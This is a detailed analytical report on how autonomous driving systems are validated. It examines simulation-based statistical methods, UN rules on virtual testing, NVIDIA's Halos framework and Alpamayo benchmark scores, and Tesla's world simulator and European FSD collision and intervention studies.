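Crashes are much harder to estimate this way than average distances. If a system crashes once in 100,000 drives, the chance of seeing a crash in 138 paired drives is about 0.14%. F will almost always be zero in all 138, whatever the simulator's results. Because F doesn't vary, the calculated β is zero and the simulations don't affect the estimate. The method then estimates a crash rate of zero with no uncertainty, which is wrong because, by the rule of three, 138 drives without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 2%.

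Even if testers knew the correlation from elsewhere, they would still need a lot of road driving. For rare failures, ρ² is roughly the share of road failures that also occur in simulation multiplied by the share of simulated failures that also occur on the road. If both shares were 80%, ρ² would be 0.64, and unlimited simulation could reduce the road driving needed by about 64%. If a precise estimate took 300 million miles without simulation, testers would still need to drive more than 100 million.

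A simulator that is poor on either count does little to reduce the variance. If it catches 90% of real failures but only 10% of its reported failures are real, ρ² is about 0.09, and at least 91% of the variance remains. It could still be useful for finding individual faults, because engineers can check each reported failure, but not for estimating how often those faults occur.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages rather than rare, severe outcomes. The method also assumes that the real and simulated drives come from the same mix of situations. Results from a guided search violate this assumption, so testers have to reweight them before adding them to the extra simulations.

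### Credibility rules for virtual tests

Regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer submits simulation results as evidence. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, the Level 2 category that includes supervised systems such as FSD. Manufacturers may use virtual tests to support an application for approval, but they must show that the simulation tools are credible for that purpose.

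An annex to the regulation requires the manufacturer to explain what the tools can and cannot simulate, where their data comes from and how it checked the software. The manufacturer must also compare simulated results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The annex does not set one agreement rate that every simulator must reach. That is sensible, given how little SimFusion's overall rates revealed about failures, but much then depends on which scenarios the manufacturer compares and how closely the approval authority examines them.

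A new UN regulation for automated driving systems, which drive without constant human supervision, takes a similar approach to virtual testing. It is not yet in force. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to a vote in June, and new UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of using the UN approval system, so neither regulation requires Tesla or Mercedes-Benz to prove that a simulator is credible before selling a system there.

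## What NVIDIA has published about validating DRIVE AV

NVIDIA has published a method for gathering safety evidence, an open simulator with reconstructed scenes, and test scores for its Alpamayo research models. The brief *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) describes the method, which takes a developer from a written safety requirement to an argument that a car is safe enough to sell. The method covers Level 2 to Level 4 systems, and NVIDIA wants to sell parts of it to other companies. The brief doesn't state which steps NVIDIA has completed for DRIVE AV.

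### Setting a target

Topan and colleagues start from human driving, which causes about one death in every 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours, depending on the region. At an average speed of 30 mph, the American rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles is about one per 3 million hours, which falls in this range. They then apply a rough safety factor of ten, which gives a target for automated systems of at most one death in 10⁷ to 10⁸ hours. They acknowledge that people disagree about the right target and use theirs to show how much testing is necessary.

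No test fleet can drive that far before a launch, so NVIDIA combines road tests, simulation and monitoring of cars already on sale. It also divides safety into narrower requirements, each with its own target, and gives four examples.

| Requirement | Automation level | Example target |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking works in the NCAP test where the car turns across the path of an oncoming one | Level 2 | Pass all variations "with additional fuzzing" |
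| Emergency braking does not trigger without cause at high speed | Level 2 | One failure per 10,000 hours |
| The car avoids collisions that could cause serious injury at unprotected intersections | "Level 2++" | One serious conflict per 20,000 hours |
| The cameras make no obstacle errors that affect lane changes | Level 4 | One failure per 10,000 hours |

These are illustrations, not test results, and the brief doesn't present them as DRIVE AV's actual requirements.

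If 100,000 customers each used the system for an hour a day, the intersection target would allow a total of five serious conflicts a day. It counts only conflicts that a driver could not generally be expected to control. Even if nobody died anywhere except at intersections, at most one in 500 of these conflicts could be fatal without exceeding the target of one death per 10⁷ hours. The brief gives no conversion between the two targets.

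### From recorded drives to a safety case

Topan and colleagues trace the intersection requirement through the whole process. At an unprotected intersection, no signal stops the traffic that the car has to cross.

The first step is to collect enough driving hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that conflicts occur less than once per 20,000 hours requires about 60,000 hours without a conflict. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would need 60 days. If one conflict occurred, the requirement would rise to about 95,000 hours. The test driving also has to resemble customers' driving, since extra hours on motorways would include very few intersections.

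Software then labels the recordings with the positions of road users, the lanes and the weather, and people supervise some of this work. Labelling errors can affect the final result. If the labels miss 10% of the intersections, the 60,000 hours contain only as many tested intersections as 54,000 correctly labelled hours would, so finding no conflicts supports a rate of one conflict per 18,000 hours. The true rate could be higher if the software tends to miss the most confusing intersections. Topan and colleagues say that developers must measure these errors and allow for them, but give no error rates for NVIDIA's own tools.

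The next step, curation, cuts the recordings down to the parts that matter. If the cars made two unprotected turns an hour and each took 20 seconds, 60,000 hours would contain 120,000 turns, or about 670 hours of driving. A developer could simulate only those hours, about 1% of the total. NVIDIA also has a search tool that finds recordings of similar situations even when their labels differ.

The software under test then drives the recorded turns in a closed-loop simulation. The software may start a turn a second earlier than the recorded car did, so the simulator has to render views that the cameras never recorded. Topan and colleagues also require the surrounding traffic to respond to the car. They recommend NuRec, NVIDIA's neural reconstruction software, for this.

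Testing the false-braking requirement takes much less computation. The system fails as soon as the emergency brakes trigger on a clear road, regardless of what the car would have done next, so the developer can replay the recorded sensor data in open loop.

A program called an analyser checks each simulated run. For the intersection requirement, it looks for collisions likely to cause at least severe injuries. But the target refers to conflicts that a driver could not generally control, and the brief doesn't explain how the analyser identifies them. If the simulator has no driver model, the test might count crashes that an attentive driver would have prevented. It might also leave out near misses that no driver could have influenced.

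NVIDIA tunes its analysers to flag doubtful cases, and people review only the flagged runs. The reviewers' decisions affect the reported rate. If the analyser flags 40 turns and the reviewers dismiss 39, the one remaining failure makes 60,000 hours insufficient.

The simulator can also miss failures. If it reproduces only 80% of the conflicts that would occur on the road, 60,000 simulated hours without a conflict support only a claim of at most one conflict per 16,000 hours on the road, which falls short of the target.

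The reviewed results go into the safety case, the structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument needs more than an acceptable overall accident rate. Topan and colleagues use safety researcher Philip Koopman's example of a system that has fewer accidents than human drivers, but whose accidents mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. The developer of such a system might have to improve it or restrict its use, for instance by asking the driver to take over at certain intersections. After launch, the developer uses recordings from customers' cars to check its assumptions about how they are driven.

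Reusing the same recordings can undermine the statistics. Suppose a simulated turn ends in a crash, engineers retrain the model to fix it, and the new version passes all 60,000 hours. The pass shows that the fix works on those recordings, but the engineers used them to change the model, so they are no longer the independent sample that the rule of three requires. Collecting 60,000 new hours for each of six updates a year would require the hundred test cars to drive almost every day. Topan and colleagues mention the risk of overfitting, but they don't explain how NVIDIA avoids it.

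### Changing scenarios without searching for failures

Even 60,000 hours of recordings will contain few examples of the rarest dangers. Topan and colleagues take ideas for these from research papers and national crash databases, then create new scenarios or alter recorded ones. NVIDIA mostly alters recorded ones, a process called perturbation. In the intersection example, a tester could change the car's approach speed, make a crossing vehicle arrive earlier, or add a vehicle that blocks the view. Another NVIDIA tool, Cosmos Transfer, can add rain, snow or wildfire smoke to the images.

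This is close to falsification, but the brief doesn't describe an optimiser that uses one run's result to choose the next. It also doesn't define the "additional fuzzing" in the emergency-braking target, though fuzzing usually means testing many random or slightly altered inputs. Passing every variation is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were and what ranges they covered. If 100 random variations produce no failure, there is 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the range would cause one. A guided search might find that part of the range in fewer runs.

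NVIDIA may run guided searches that it hasn't described. Its framework would make them fairly easy to add, because the simulator, the driving system and the analyser communicate through standard interfaces, so engineers can replace one without changing the others. An optimiser could read the analyser's result and send the simulator a new approach speed, but the analyser would need to return a robustness value rather than a pass or fail.

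Altered scenarios also need to be counted separately from recorded ones. A recorded turn comes from a known amount of driving, but 1,000 altered versions of it with an oncoming lorry don't represent 1,000 turns by customers. Topan and colleagues base their statistical claims on real recordings and use altered ones to cover rare dangers. But both kinds go into the same dataset, and the brief doesn't explain how they contribute to the final failure rate.

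### Checking the simulator against a recorded drive

The framework includes a direct test of the simulator, called a log-to-simulation consistency check. Engineers rerun a recorded drive in simulation with the same vehicle build, software version and sensor inputs. Any difference between the recorded and simulated drives measures the simulator's error. NVIDIA's Sim2Val method uses pairs of real and simulated drives like these to correct estimates of road performance.

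The brief doesn't make clear whether "the same sensor inputs" means the original camera images or newly rendered ones. If the simulator feeds the software the original images, the check covers the simulated vehicle and timing but not the rendering. If it renders the images again, the check also covers the rendering, but mostly from positions close to those of the real cameras.

In either case, the check covers only what happened on the recorded drive. Suppose the real car approached an intersection at 10 m/s and braked gently at 2 m/s², stopping in 25 metres, and the simulation matches this almost exactly. The tester then makes the oncoming car arrive earlier, so the software has to brake as hard as it can. If the simulator assumes 7 m/s² but the real car can manage only 6, the simulated car stops 1.2 metres sooner than the real car would. The consistency check could not reveal this error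 because the recorded drive contained no hard braking.

The appearance of other vehicles can cause similar errors. *RECAST* (2026) compared several ways of rendering another vehicle, using the same driving model throughout, a research planner called GTRS-Dense. The other vehicle cut in, approached from the opposite direction or stood still facing the car. Each rendering method went through 54 repeatable runs, and the driving results differed between methods. A simulator that reproduces a recorded drive well can therefore still give a misleading result when the tester moves a vehicle and exposes a side that the cameras never recorded.

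There is also no recording to compare with the simulated traffic's response to the altered situation. A tester could cover some of these gaps by staging a few altered scenarios on a track and running the consistency check on those drives. Topan and colleagues recommend measuring simulator error throughout development and including it in the safety argument for each requirement, but they publish no measured errors.

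### The public simulator and its scenes

Outsiders can use some of the same technology through NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. It runs the driving model, image renderer, traffic, vehicle controller and physics as separate programs, so a tester can replace any of them. NuRec produces AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes.

NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a product information page, lists more than 1,500 public scenes of about 20 seconds each, or a little over eight hours in total. Even if a model drove all of them without a failure and the scenes matched ordinary driving, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about one per three hours. The scenes are useful for finding faults, but there are far too few to test the targets in the Halos brief.

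The dataset licence may also make it hard to publish the results of a search. It forbids redistribution and derivative works and expires 12 months after the first download. A researcher who alters a scene until a model crashes might have to publish only the changes and let others apply them to their own copies of the dataset.

NVIDIA also runs a public competition with the research organisation KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong. Teams submit driving models, and the organisers run them on private scenes. The main track uses scenes from nine countries in Europe, Asia and North America. Gao and colleagues explain that its ranking uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates a model's ability from its results across the scenes. Each team may make three official submissions a month, so teams can't use the private scenes for a search that takes thousands of runs, but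 they can run one on their own computers with the public scenes.

The competition has exposed errors in the test oracle. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) reports that, in an earlier version, some scenes could register a violation even when the car followed the recorded human path. The organisers fixed this before reopening the competition in September. In October, they corrected another error that wrongly failed cars for leaving their permitted corridor, and they rescored all existing entries.

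Any team that builds a scenario library could first run the recorded human drive through the oracle, which is a simple way to find false alarms. The organisers were open about these errors, which gives outsiders a reason to trust the corrected results. DRIVE AV's analysers could contain similar errors, but outsiders have no comparable record of how often NVIDIA has found and corrected them.

### Alpamayo's score of 0.81

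NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), is the source of a widely repeated result for the company's open models, an AlpaSim score of 0.81 ± 0.01 over 910 scenarios. The card doesn't define the score. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a paper about a competing research model, defines it as the average distance travelled between events, meaning close encounters with other road users or departures from the road. One version of the score counts only events that were the car's fault.

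The paper doesn't state a unit for the distance per event, but its figures fit kilometres. In its test of Alpamayo 1, 6% of runs had an at-fault close encounter and 17% left the road, or about 23 events per 100 runs. If the car drove 0.58 kilometres per event, it would have covered about 13 kilometres in those 100 runs, or 130 metres in each. That is an average speed of 24 km/h over 20 seconds, which is plausible for city streets.

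If the unit is kilometres, a score of 0.81 means one event about every 810 metres, or every 97 seconds at 30 km/h. Not every event is a crash, and NVIDIA describes the test as covering unusual situations, so a model should do better in ordinary traffic. Even so, the score is far from the rates in the Halos brief.

The same model has several very different scores:

| Test | Scenes | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
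|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's model card | 910 | – | 0.81 |
| NVIDIA's August 2026 figures | 913 for Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, at-fault events | 916 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, all events | 916 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Three additional scenes could not have raised Alpamayo 1.5's score from 0.81 to 1.37. NVIDIA probably changed the scoring, the simulator or the model's settings, but it published the figures without an explanation. The newer score may leave out events that were not the car's fault. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, leaving out such events nearly doubles the model's score.

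The rendering may also have changed. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) announced higher-quality images with NuRec version 26.02. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), which tested smaller versions of driving models, used scenes from one fixed release so that later renderings could not affect its results. Anyone publishing a score should likewise state which release they used.

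The change also makes it unclear how much Alpamayo improved between versions. The score nearly doubles in NVIDIA's August figures, but if the 0.73 comes from the older test, it should be compared with 0.81, a gain of only 11%. The open-loop improvement is unclear for the same reason. Alpamayo 1.5's error was 1.11 metres on an older set of 937 samples and 0.916 metres on a newer set of 1,434, while the August figures list 1.22 metres for Alpamayo 1.

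*Qwen-Drive-1.0* even ranks Alpamayo 1 above its successor. Its researchers tested all the models under the same conditions, which may still have suited one version of Alpamayo better than the other. They had little obvious reason to favour Alpamayo 1, which also beat their own model. To find the cause, NVIDIA and the Qwen-Drive researchers would need to run the same scenes with the same settings.

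Excluding events that were not the car's fault can hide problems too. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* reports that AlpaSim counts front and side impacts as the car's fault but not rear ones. This is reasonable when a replayed car behind cannot slow down, but a model that brakes suddenly on a clear road could cause a rear collision without affecting its at-fault score. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, Alpamayo 1.5 had a close encounter in 37% of runs, and AlpaSim classed it as the car's fault in only 11% of runs. A tester looking for needless braking would need to examine the other 26% of runs.

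The model card also lists several improvements from NVIDIA's methods, including a 35% reduction in road departures and the 37% gain in consistency between Alpamayo's explanations and its driving. NVIDIA left an internal note right after these figures: "TODO: update the number when have 10B model." The figures may therefore come from a model of a different size. The 0.81 appears in a separate part of the card, so the note doesn't necessarily apply to it.

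None of these scores is a test result for DRIVE AV, because the published Alpamayo models run in data centres, not in cars.

### What outside assessors checked

Topan and colleagues report that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, completed an independent assessment of NVIDIA's Level 4 system. The assessors compared NVIDIA's safety management plans and testing strategy with three standards. ISO 26262 covers dangers from malfunctions, such as a failed computer. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as a camera system that cannot recognise an unusual vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the use of AI in road vehicles.

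This is useful evidence that NVIDIA has planned its safety work in line with recognised standards, but a good test strategy doesn't show that the system passed the tests. The assessment concerned a Level 4 system on NVIDIA's Hyperion 10 platform, whereas the Mercedes feature is Level 2. NVIDIA also lists a certification by TÜV SÜD, a separate company, for DriveOS, the operating system in its car computers. That certification makes a software fault less likely to interrupt the driving model, but it doesn't cover whether the model detects a cyclist. Physical tests of a car, such as Euro NCAP's test of the Mercedes CLA, provide a different kind of evidence.

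The Halos brief contains no failure rates for DRIVE AV, no measured simulator error and no results from searches for failures. To check the intersection requirement alone, an outsider would need to know which software version NVIDIA tested, how many hours of driving the recordings covered, and how many conflicts the analyser flagged and the reviewers dismissed. They would also need to know whether the end-to-end model drove alone or with the classical safety stack. Separate figures for the two setups would show how often the model relies on the safety stack to prevent a crash.

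## What Tesla has published about validating FSD

Tesla has published much more road data than NVIDIA, but much less about its simulator. The main public account of the simulator is a conference talk from October 2025, and most of the road data is on a web page that Tesla prepared for European regulators. Both sources are about FSD itself rather than a research model, but neither covers version 15.

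### A simulator that generates camera video

Ashok Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, gave the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* at a workshop of ICCV, a computer vision conference. He described evaluation as the hardest part of building an end-to-end system. He pointed to the gap between open-loop results and actual driving, and said a random sample of recordings is mostly dull highway driving. Tesla therefore selects recordings for its test sets and also runs the driving network in closed loop, inside what Elluswamy called a world simulator.

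Like NVIDIA's OmniDreams, Tesla's simulator is a neural network that generates camera images in response to the car's actions. Tesla's generates images for all eight cameras at once. Its training recordings don't have to show good driving, because the network only has to learn what the cameras would capture after each action.

Tesla uses the simulator to replay old failures. In Elluswamy's example, an earlier version of FSD had passed rather close to a pedestrian who came out from behind a car. In the simulator, a newer version started moving over much sooner. This kind of test can show that an update has fixed a known fault, but it can't find a new one. If the engineers also trained the newer version on that scene, its success there is little evidence of how it would handle other pedestrians.

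Tesla also alters recorded scenes. Elluswamy showed a car that had stayed in its lane in the original recording but cut across FSD's path in the altered version. He called this an adversarial event and said Tesla can create many of them. This is close to falsification, but he didn't describe a guided search.

The other vehicles in the altered scene moved exactly as before. This isolates the effect of the cut-in, but it can cause spurious rear collisions, as replayed traffic does in other simulators.

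Elluswamy did not report the simulator's error against real drives. His evidence was the simulated video, in which details such as wheel rims matched between cameras and one drive stayed consistent for six minutes. That consistency is impressive, since the image quality of OmniDreams deteriorated measurably within 20 seconds. But a convincing video can still show the car slowing at the wrong rate on a wet road. Elluswamy also said that the simulator can run in nearly real time with less computation, but he did not say whether reducing the computation changes any test results.

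He didn't explain how Tesla detects a collision in generated video, either. A conventional simulator tracks every object's position, but here a test oracle may have to infer the positions from the images. If it uses a network with the same weaknesses as FSD, both could miss the same cyclist. The simulator may also share FSD's weaknesses because both learn from Tesla's recordings. A type of vehicle that rarely appears in them may be hard for FSD to recognise and for the simulator to generate.

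Tesla has enough data to measure some of these errors. It counted 382 collisions in North America in the first ten months of 2025 that were serious enough to set off airbags or similar restraints and had FSD active during or shortly before them. Engineers could start a simulation a few seconds before each collision, with the same software version, and count how many collisions recur. They could also simulate near misses and ordinary drives to look for spurious failures. Tesla may already do this, but it has published no such comparison.

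Nebot and Berrio Perez describe another check developers can run before an update. The new model proposes paths for recorded fleet drives, and software ranks the paths for safety and comfort. Because the test uses recorded drives, it avoids errors in generated images, but it has the usual limits of an open-loop test.

### Why FSD needed exemptions in Europe

The road data comes mostly from Tesla's *Article 39*, a public dashboard of eight studies. It is named after Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which lets authorities approve new technology that doesn't fit existing rules, as UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* explains. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Sighs At EU-Wide FSD Approval Delay*, a national authority can grant a temporary permit if the technology offers comparable safety. Other member states can accept that permit, and the authority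 can ask for it to cover the whole EU.

*The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Dutch authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that 12 of the 27 member states had approved it by 25 November and that the EU committee's meeting had been postponed again. EU-wide approval needs votes from 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population, so three more small countries would not be enough.

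The rules that FSD doesn't fit are in UN Regulation No. 171, which covers Level 2 systems. Tesla requested five exemptions:

1. On highways, FSD may start manoeuvres itself and leave out requests for the driver's hands on the wheel, as long as it can monitor the driver visually.
2. It may do the same on other roads.
3. It may start a manoeuvre even if it has detected that the driver is distracted or has just issued a warning.
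4. It may corner harder than the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration.
5. In certain cases, it may exceed the detected speed limit to match the surrounding traffic.

Tesla argues that a network that learns from human driving and plans probabilistically is incompatible with rules written for deterministic software. This may justify changing a rule, but a tester can still use a recorded run to check whether the car exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration.

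None of the eight studies uses simulation.

| Study | Subject | Source of the FSD data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miles by road type | Customers in North America, test cars in Europe | Manually driven Teslas |
| 2 | Emergency braking and harsh manoeuvres | Customers in North America, test cars in Europe | Manually driven Teslas with active safety features |
| 3 | Lane changes | Customers in North America, test cars in Europe | Manual lane changes |
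| 4 | Driver fatigue on highways | Customers in North America | Manually driven Teslas with active safety features |
| 5 | Collisions | Customers in North America | Manually driven Teslas with and without active safety features |
| 6 | Engineering mileage | Test cars in Europe | None for FSD's results |
| 7 | Fixed routes | Test cars in six European cities | None |
| 8 | Driving above the speed limit | Test cars in Europe | Surrounding traffic |

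Tesla's public argument depends entirely on real driving. It may also have given RDW unpublished simulation results, since UN Regulation No. 171 accepts virtual tests.

### Collision rates in the customer fleet

The fifth study compares collision rates with FSD and with manual driving in North America from January to October 2025. The main comparison group is manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. A minor collision doesn't set off any of these restraints but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it, which is sensible because it includes cases where the driver takes over too late.

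The table shows major collisions per million miles, along with Tesla's figures for manual driving in Europe.

| Type of road | FSD, North America | Manual, North America | FSD compared with manual | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower | 0.117 |
| Main through roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower | 0.252 |
| Urban collector roads | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower | 0.454 |
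| Local access roads | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower | 0.619 |

Minor collisions were 48% to 59% less frequent with FSD. These differences are too large and consistent to be due to chance, since the North American figures cover 1.9 billion miles with FSD and 25 billion miles of manual driving. Teslas using FSD had 71% to 90% fewer major collisions than Teslas without active safety features. However, the Teslas without these features are mostly early Model S and Model X cars, so their age and lack of safety features could explain much of the gap.

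Tesla states that its fleet studies don't control for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to use FSD and may switch it off in heavy rain or before an awkward junction, in which case the most dangerous miles count as manual driving.

Suppose, for example, that FSD has no effect on safety and that collisions are four times as frequent in difficult conditions as in easy ones. If half of the manual miles but only a tenth of the FSD miles are driven in difficult conditions, the average collision rate is 2.5 times the easy-condition rate for manual driving and 1.3 times for FSD. FSD would then appear to reduce collisions by 48%, about the same as Tesla's result for urban collector roads.

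That would require drivers to be very selective about when they use FSD, and even if they never used it in difficult conditions, the apparent reduction in this example would be only 60%. Explaining the 69% reduction on main through roads this way would require an even larger difference in conditions. FSD with a supervising driver may well be safer than manual driving, but the study can't show by how much.

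Circumstances other than FSD can greatly affect how often Teslas crash. People driving Teslas manually in Europe had 38% to 45% fewer major collisions than those driving manually in North America. Tesla still claims that FSD in North America beats European manual driving on every type of road, but its own figures show no clear difference on highways or local access roads.

The manual-driving group in the collision study also includes people who don't have FSD and cars with older computers, while the FSD group contains only cars with Hardware 4 (also called AI4). Tesla could compare each owner's FSD driving with the same owner's manual driving on the same roads, in similar weather and at similar times of day. The difference would still depend on when owners choose to use FSD, but it would be easier to interpret.

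The definition of a collision could also exclude some crashes that kill pedestrians. If a 2,000-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h. Unless a restraint deploys, the crash counts as neither major nor minor. This applies to manual driving as well, but it means that the study provides little evidence of how well FSD protects pedestrians.

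### Collision figures from European customers

Tesla has also released collision figures for about 70,000 customers in the first five European countries to approve FSD. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that they had 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres with FSD between April and August 2026. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 627 in 1,295.7 million kilometres, a rate 4.1 times as high.

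Part of this difference comes from the mix of roads. Highways made up 64% of the FSD distance but 45% of the manual distance. If the manual drivers had covered the same mix of roads as FSD at their own collision rates, they would have had about 40.5 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres. This reduces the ratio from 4.1 to 3.4. Because FSD had only 12 collisions, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.9 and 6.5. The period also contained no winter driving.

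Even so, these figures are more relevant to European approval than the American ones. EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) reports that Tesla gave misleading American safety statistics to two European governments. EVwire objects that these were marketing figures and that RDW didn't base its decision on them. Both outlets agree that the American figures don't describe the version that Europe approved, so Tesla's North American studies are also limited evidence about that version.

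According to *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026), RDW's own experts re-ran Tesla's statistical analysis. Re-running it can find calculation errors, but it can't add weather or traffic data that Tesla didn't have.

### Near misses and lane changes

Serious collisions are rare, so Tesla also counts events that may come before them. In North America, automatic emergency braking activated 73% to 84% less often per mile with FSD than in manual driving. This could mean that FSD keeps a greater distance from other vehicles and brakes earlier. But if neither FSD nor the emergency braking system detects a pedestrian, the near miss won't appear in the data.

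In Europe, Tesla's test cars had 92% fewer emergency braking events per mile on highways than customers driving manually, 97% fewer on main through roads and 70% fewer on urban collector roads. On local access roads, the FSD rate was slightly higher, at 683 per million miles compared with 654. That result is uncertain because the cars covered only 54,000 miles on those roads and had 37 events. But FSD would most often meet children, cyclists and parked cars on these roads, so an overall reduction isn't enough to show how it performs there. Tesla's summary reports a European reduction of 77% to 97% and doesn't mention this exception.

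Tesla counts sharp cornering as each time sideways acceleration reaches 3 m/s². In North America, FSD reached that level 55% to 57% less often than manual drivers, which supports the claim that it corners more gently than Tesla's customers do. Away from highways, FSD still reached it about 365 times per 1,000 miles, or once every 2.7 miles. Tesla concludes from the comparison with manual drivers that FSD "rarely exceeds the regulatory threshold", but the comparison does not show that hard cornering is rare.

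The lane-change study has a better comparison group than the collision study, because all the cars had the same generation of computer and all their owners had turned on FSD. On highways, the rate of minor collisions was 99% lower with FSD (8 in 163 million lane changes) than with manual driving (528 in 106 million). On other roads, it was 95% lower. Tesla recorded no major collisions during FSD's lane changes.

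A hundredfold difference is surprising when FSD only halved the overall rate of minor collisions on highways. FSD may be unusually good at changing lanes, but the two groups may also contain different kinds of lane change. A person may signal and swerve to avoid a crash, while FSD may wait for a large gap. Tesla doesn't say how it classifies a lane change that FSD begins and the driver finishes. If Tesla counts these as manual, FSD's worst lane changes may be in the manual group.

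The same study is Tesla's main evidence for the third exemption, which would let FSD start a manoeuvre while the driver is distracted. Of 513 million lane changes with FSD, 2.5%, or about 13 million, came within seven seconds after a warning to the driver. Tesla concludes that drivers are attentive, but it gives no separate collision rate for these 13 million lane changes, which are the most relevant to the exemption.

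Tesla also measured where its European test drivers looked before changing lanes. With FSD, about 92% made a relevant safety check in the preceding five seconds, compared with 91% of manual drivers moving left and 81% moving right. Tesla counted a glance at the car's screen as a relevant check, although drivers may look at the screen for other reasons. The test drivers were also trained and may be more careful than customers.

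In the fatigue study, the driver monitoring system detected 67% fewer signs of fatigue per mile with FSD on North American highways. FSD might make driving less tiring, but people might also use it on different trips or at different times of day, which the study doesn't control for.

For the fifth exemption, Tesla randomly selected 708 moments when FSD was exceeding the detected speed limit in Europe and other traffic was nearby. After Tesla removed those at low speeds, FSD was driving no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic in 98% of the rest. The study doesn't report how often FSD breaks the limit or by how much, and FSD can do well on this measure while speeding if everyone nearby is speeding too. *EU-Abstimmung über Teslas autonomes Fahren wurde verschoben* (ecomento, 2026) reports that Sweden and other countries have raised a concern about speeding, which the study therefore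 doesn't answer.

### Engineering mileage without a collision

In the sixth study, Tesla's test drivers used FSD for more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries, with no collisions that Tesla attributed to FSD. Elsewhere in the study, the total is 993,940 miles.

By the rule of three, the smaller total supports a claim of at most one collision per 264,000 miles, and the larger total supports a claim of at most one per 331,000. European customers driving Teslas manually had one major or minor collision per 853,000 miles, so even the larger total is too small to show that FSD was as safe as those drivers. Showing that would take about 2.6 million miles without a collision.

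An ordinary driver could plausibly have covered Tesla's 993,940 miles without a collision. At the collision rates of European customers, and with the same mix of roads, manual driving would produce about one collision over that distance, with about a 35% chance of none. Tesla's trained drivers also drove nearly two million miles manually without a collision while collecting training data.

A driver was also ready to intervene during all of the FSD miles. The sixth study doesn't include a record of every intervention, which would reveal more about the software than the number of collisions.

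### Fixed routes through six cities

The seventh study does record interventions. Tesla's drivers repeatedly used FSD on one fixed route in each of Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome between June and November 2025. Tesla chose routes with many roundabouts, tram lines, cycle paths and complicated junctions, and says it hadn't trained FSD on any of these routes. Each encounter with a listed feature, such as a traffic light or crossing, counts as a test, which FSD fails if the driver has to intervene to keep the car safe or legal.

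FSD passed 99.0% of 233,021 tests and failed 2,267. Its pass rates were lowest for avoiding bus lanes (92.8%) and for stop signs (92.9%). It passed 97.5% of traffic light tests, but the routes had so many lights that it failed an average of 1.4 of these tests per drive.

The 611 drives covered about 22,900 kilometres, so FSD failed a test about once every 10 kilometres, or every 19 minutes. Interventions may have been less frequent than failed tests, because one intervention at a junction could fail the tests for the junction, the traffic light and the crossing. They may also have been more frequent, because Tesla didn't count interventions outside the predefined tests. The routes were deliberately difficult, so customers would probably intervene less often on ordinary trips.

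Tesla also reports no safety-critical events in any of the tests, but its test criteria don't define the term. In every failure, the driver intervened because they thought it necessary to prevent danger or a traffic violation, so some of these interventions may have prevented a crash. Tesla could check this by replaying each failure in its world simulator without the intervention, though the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

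The tests weren't independent, because Tesla's drivers passed the same lights and junctions repeatedly. If they had been, 230,000 tests without a critical event would support a claim of at most one critical event per 77,000 tests. In one group of daytime results, apparently from a single city, FSD failed at a highway exit 26 times in 113 tests. The other groups had no highway-exit failures in 507 tests. The 113 tests seem to come from repeated drives past the same exit, so they mostly show that FSD had trouble at one particular place.

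Counting each drive as one trial gives a more realistic bound of one critical event per 204 drives, or roughly 7,600 kilometres. To generalise to other city routes, a tester would have to treat the six routes as the sample. With no critical events on those six, up to 39% of similar routes could still contain a place that causes one (1 − 0.05^(1/6), at 95% confidence).

The study also combines different versions of FSD. Tesla notes elsewhere on the dashboard that its European test cars changed from version 13 to version 14 around October 2025, near the end of the fixed-route tests. An improvement or a new fault at the stop signs would not be visible in the average.

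Tesla describes the routes as a stress test, and they do contain more difficult roads than normal driving. But difficult roads don't necessarily produce dangerous situations. At a roundabout, the danger may depend on whether a cyclist arrives at the same moment as the car and a van blocks the view. On a fixed route, ordinary traffic determines these details. If a cyclist passes safely with two metres to spare, driving the route again won't show what would have happened if she had arrived half a second earlier.

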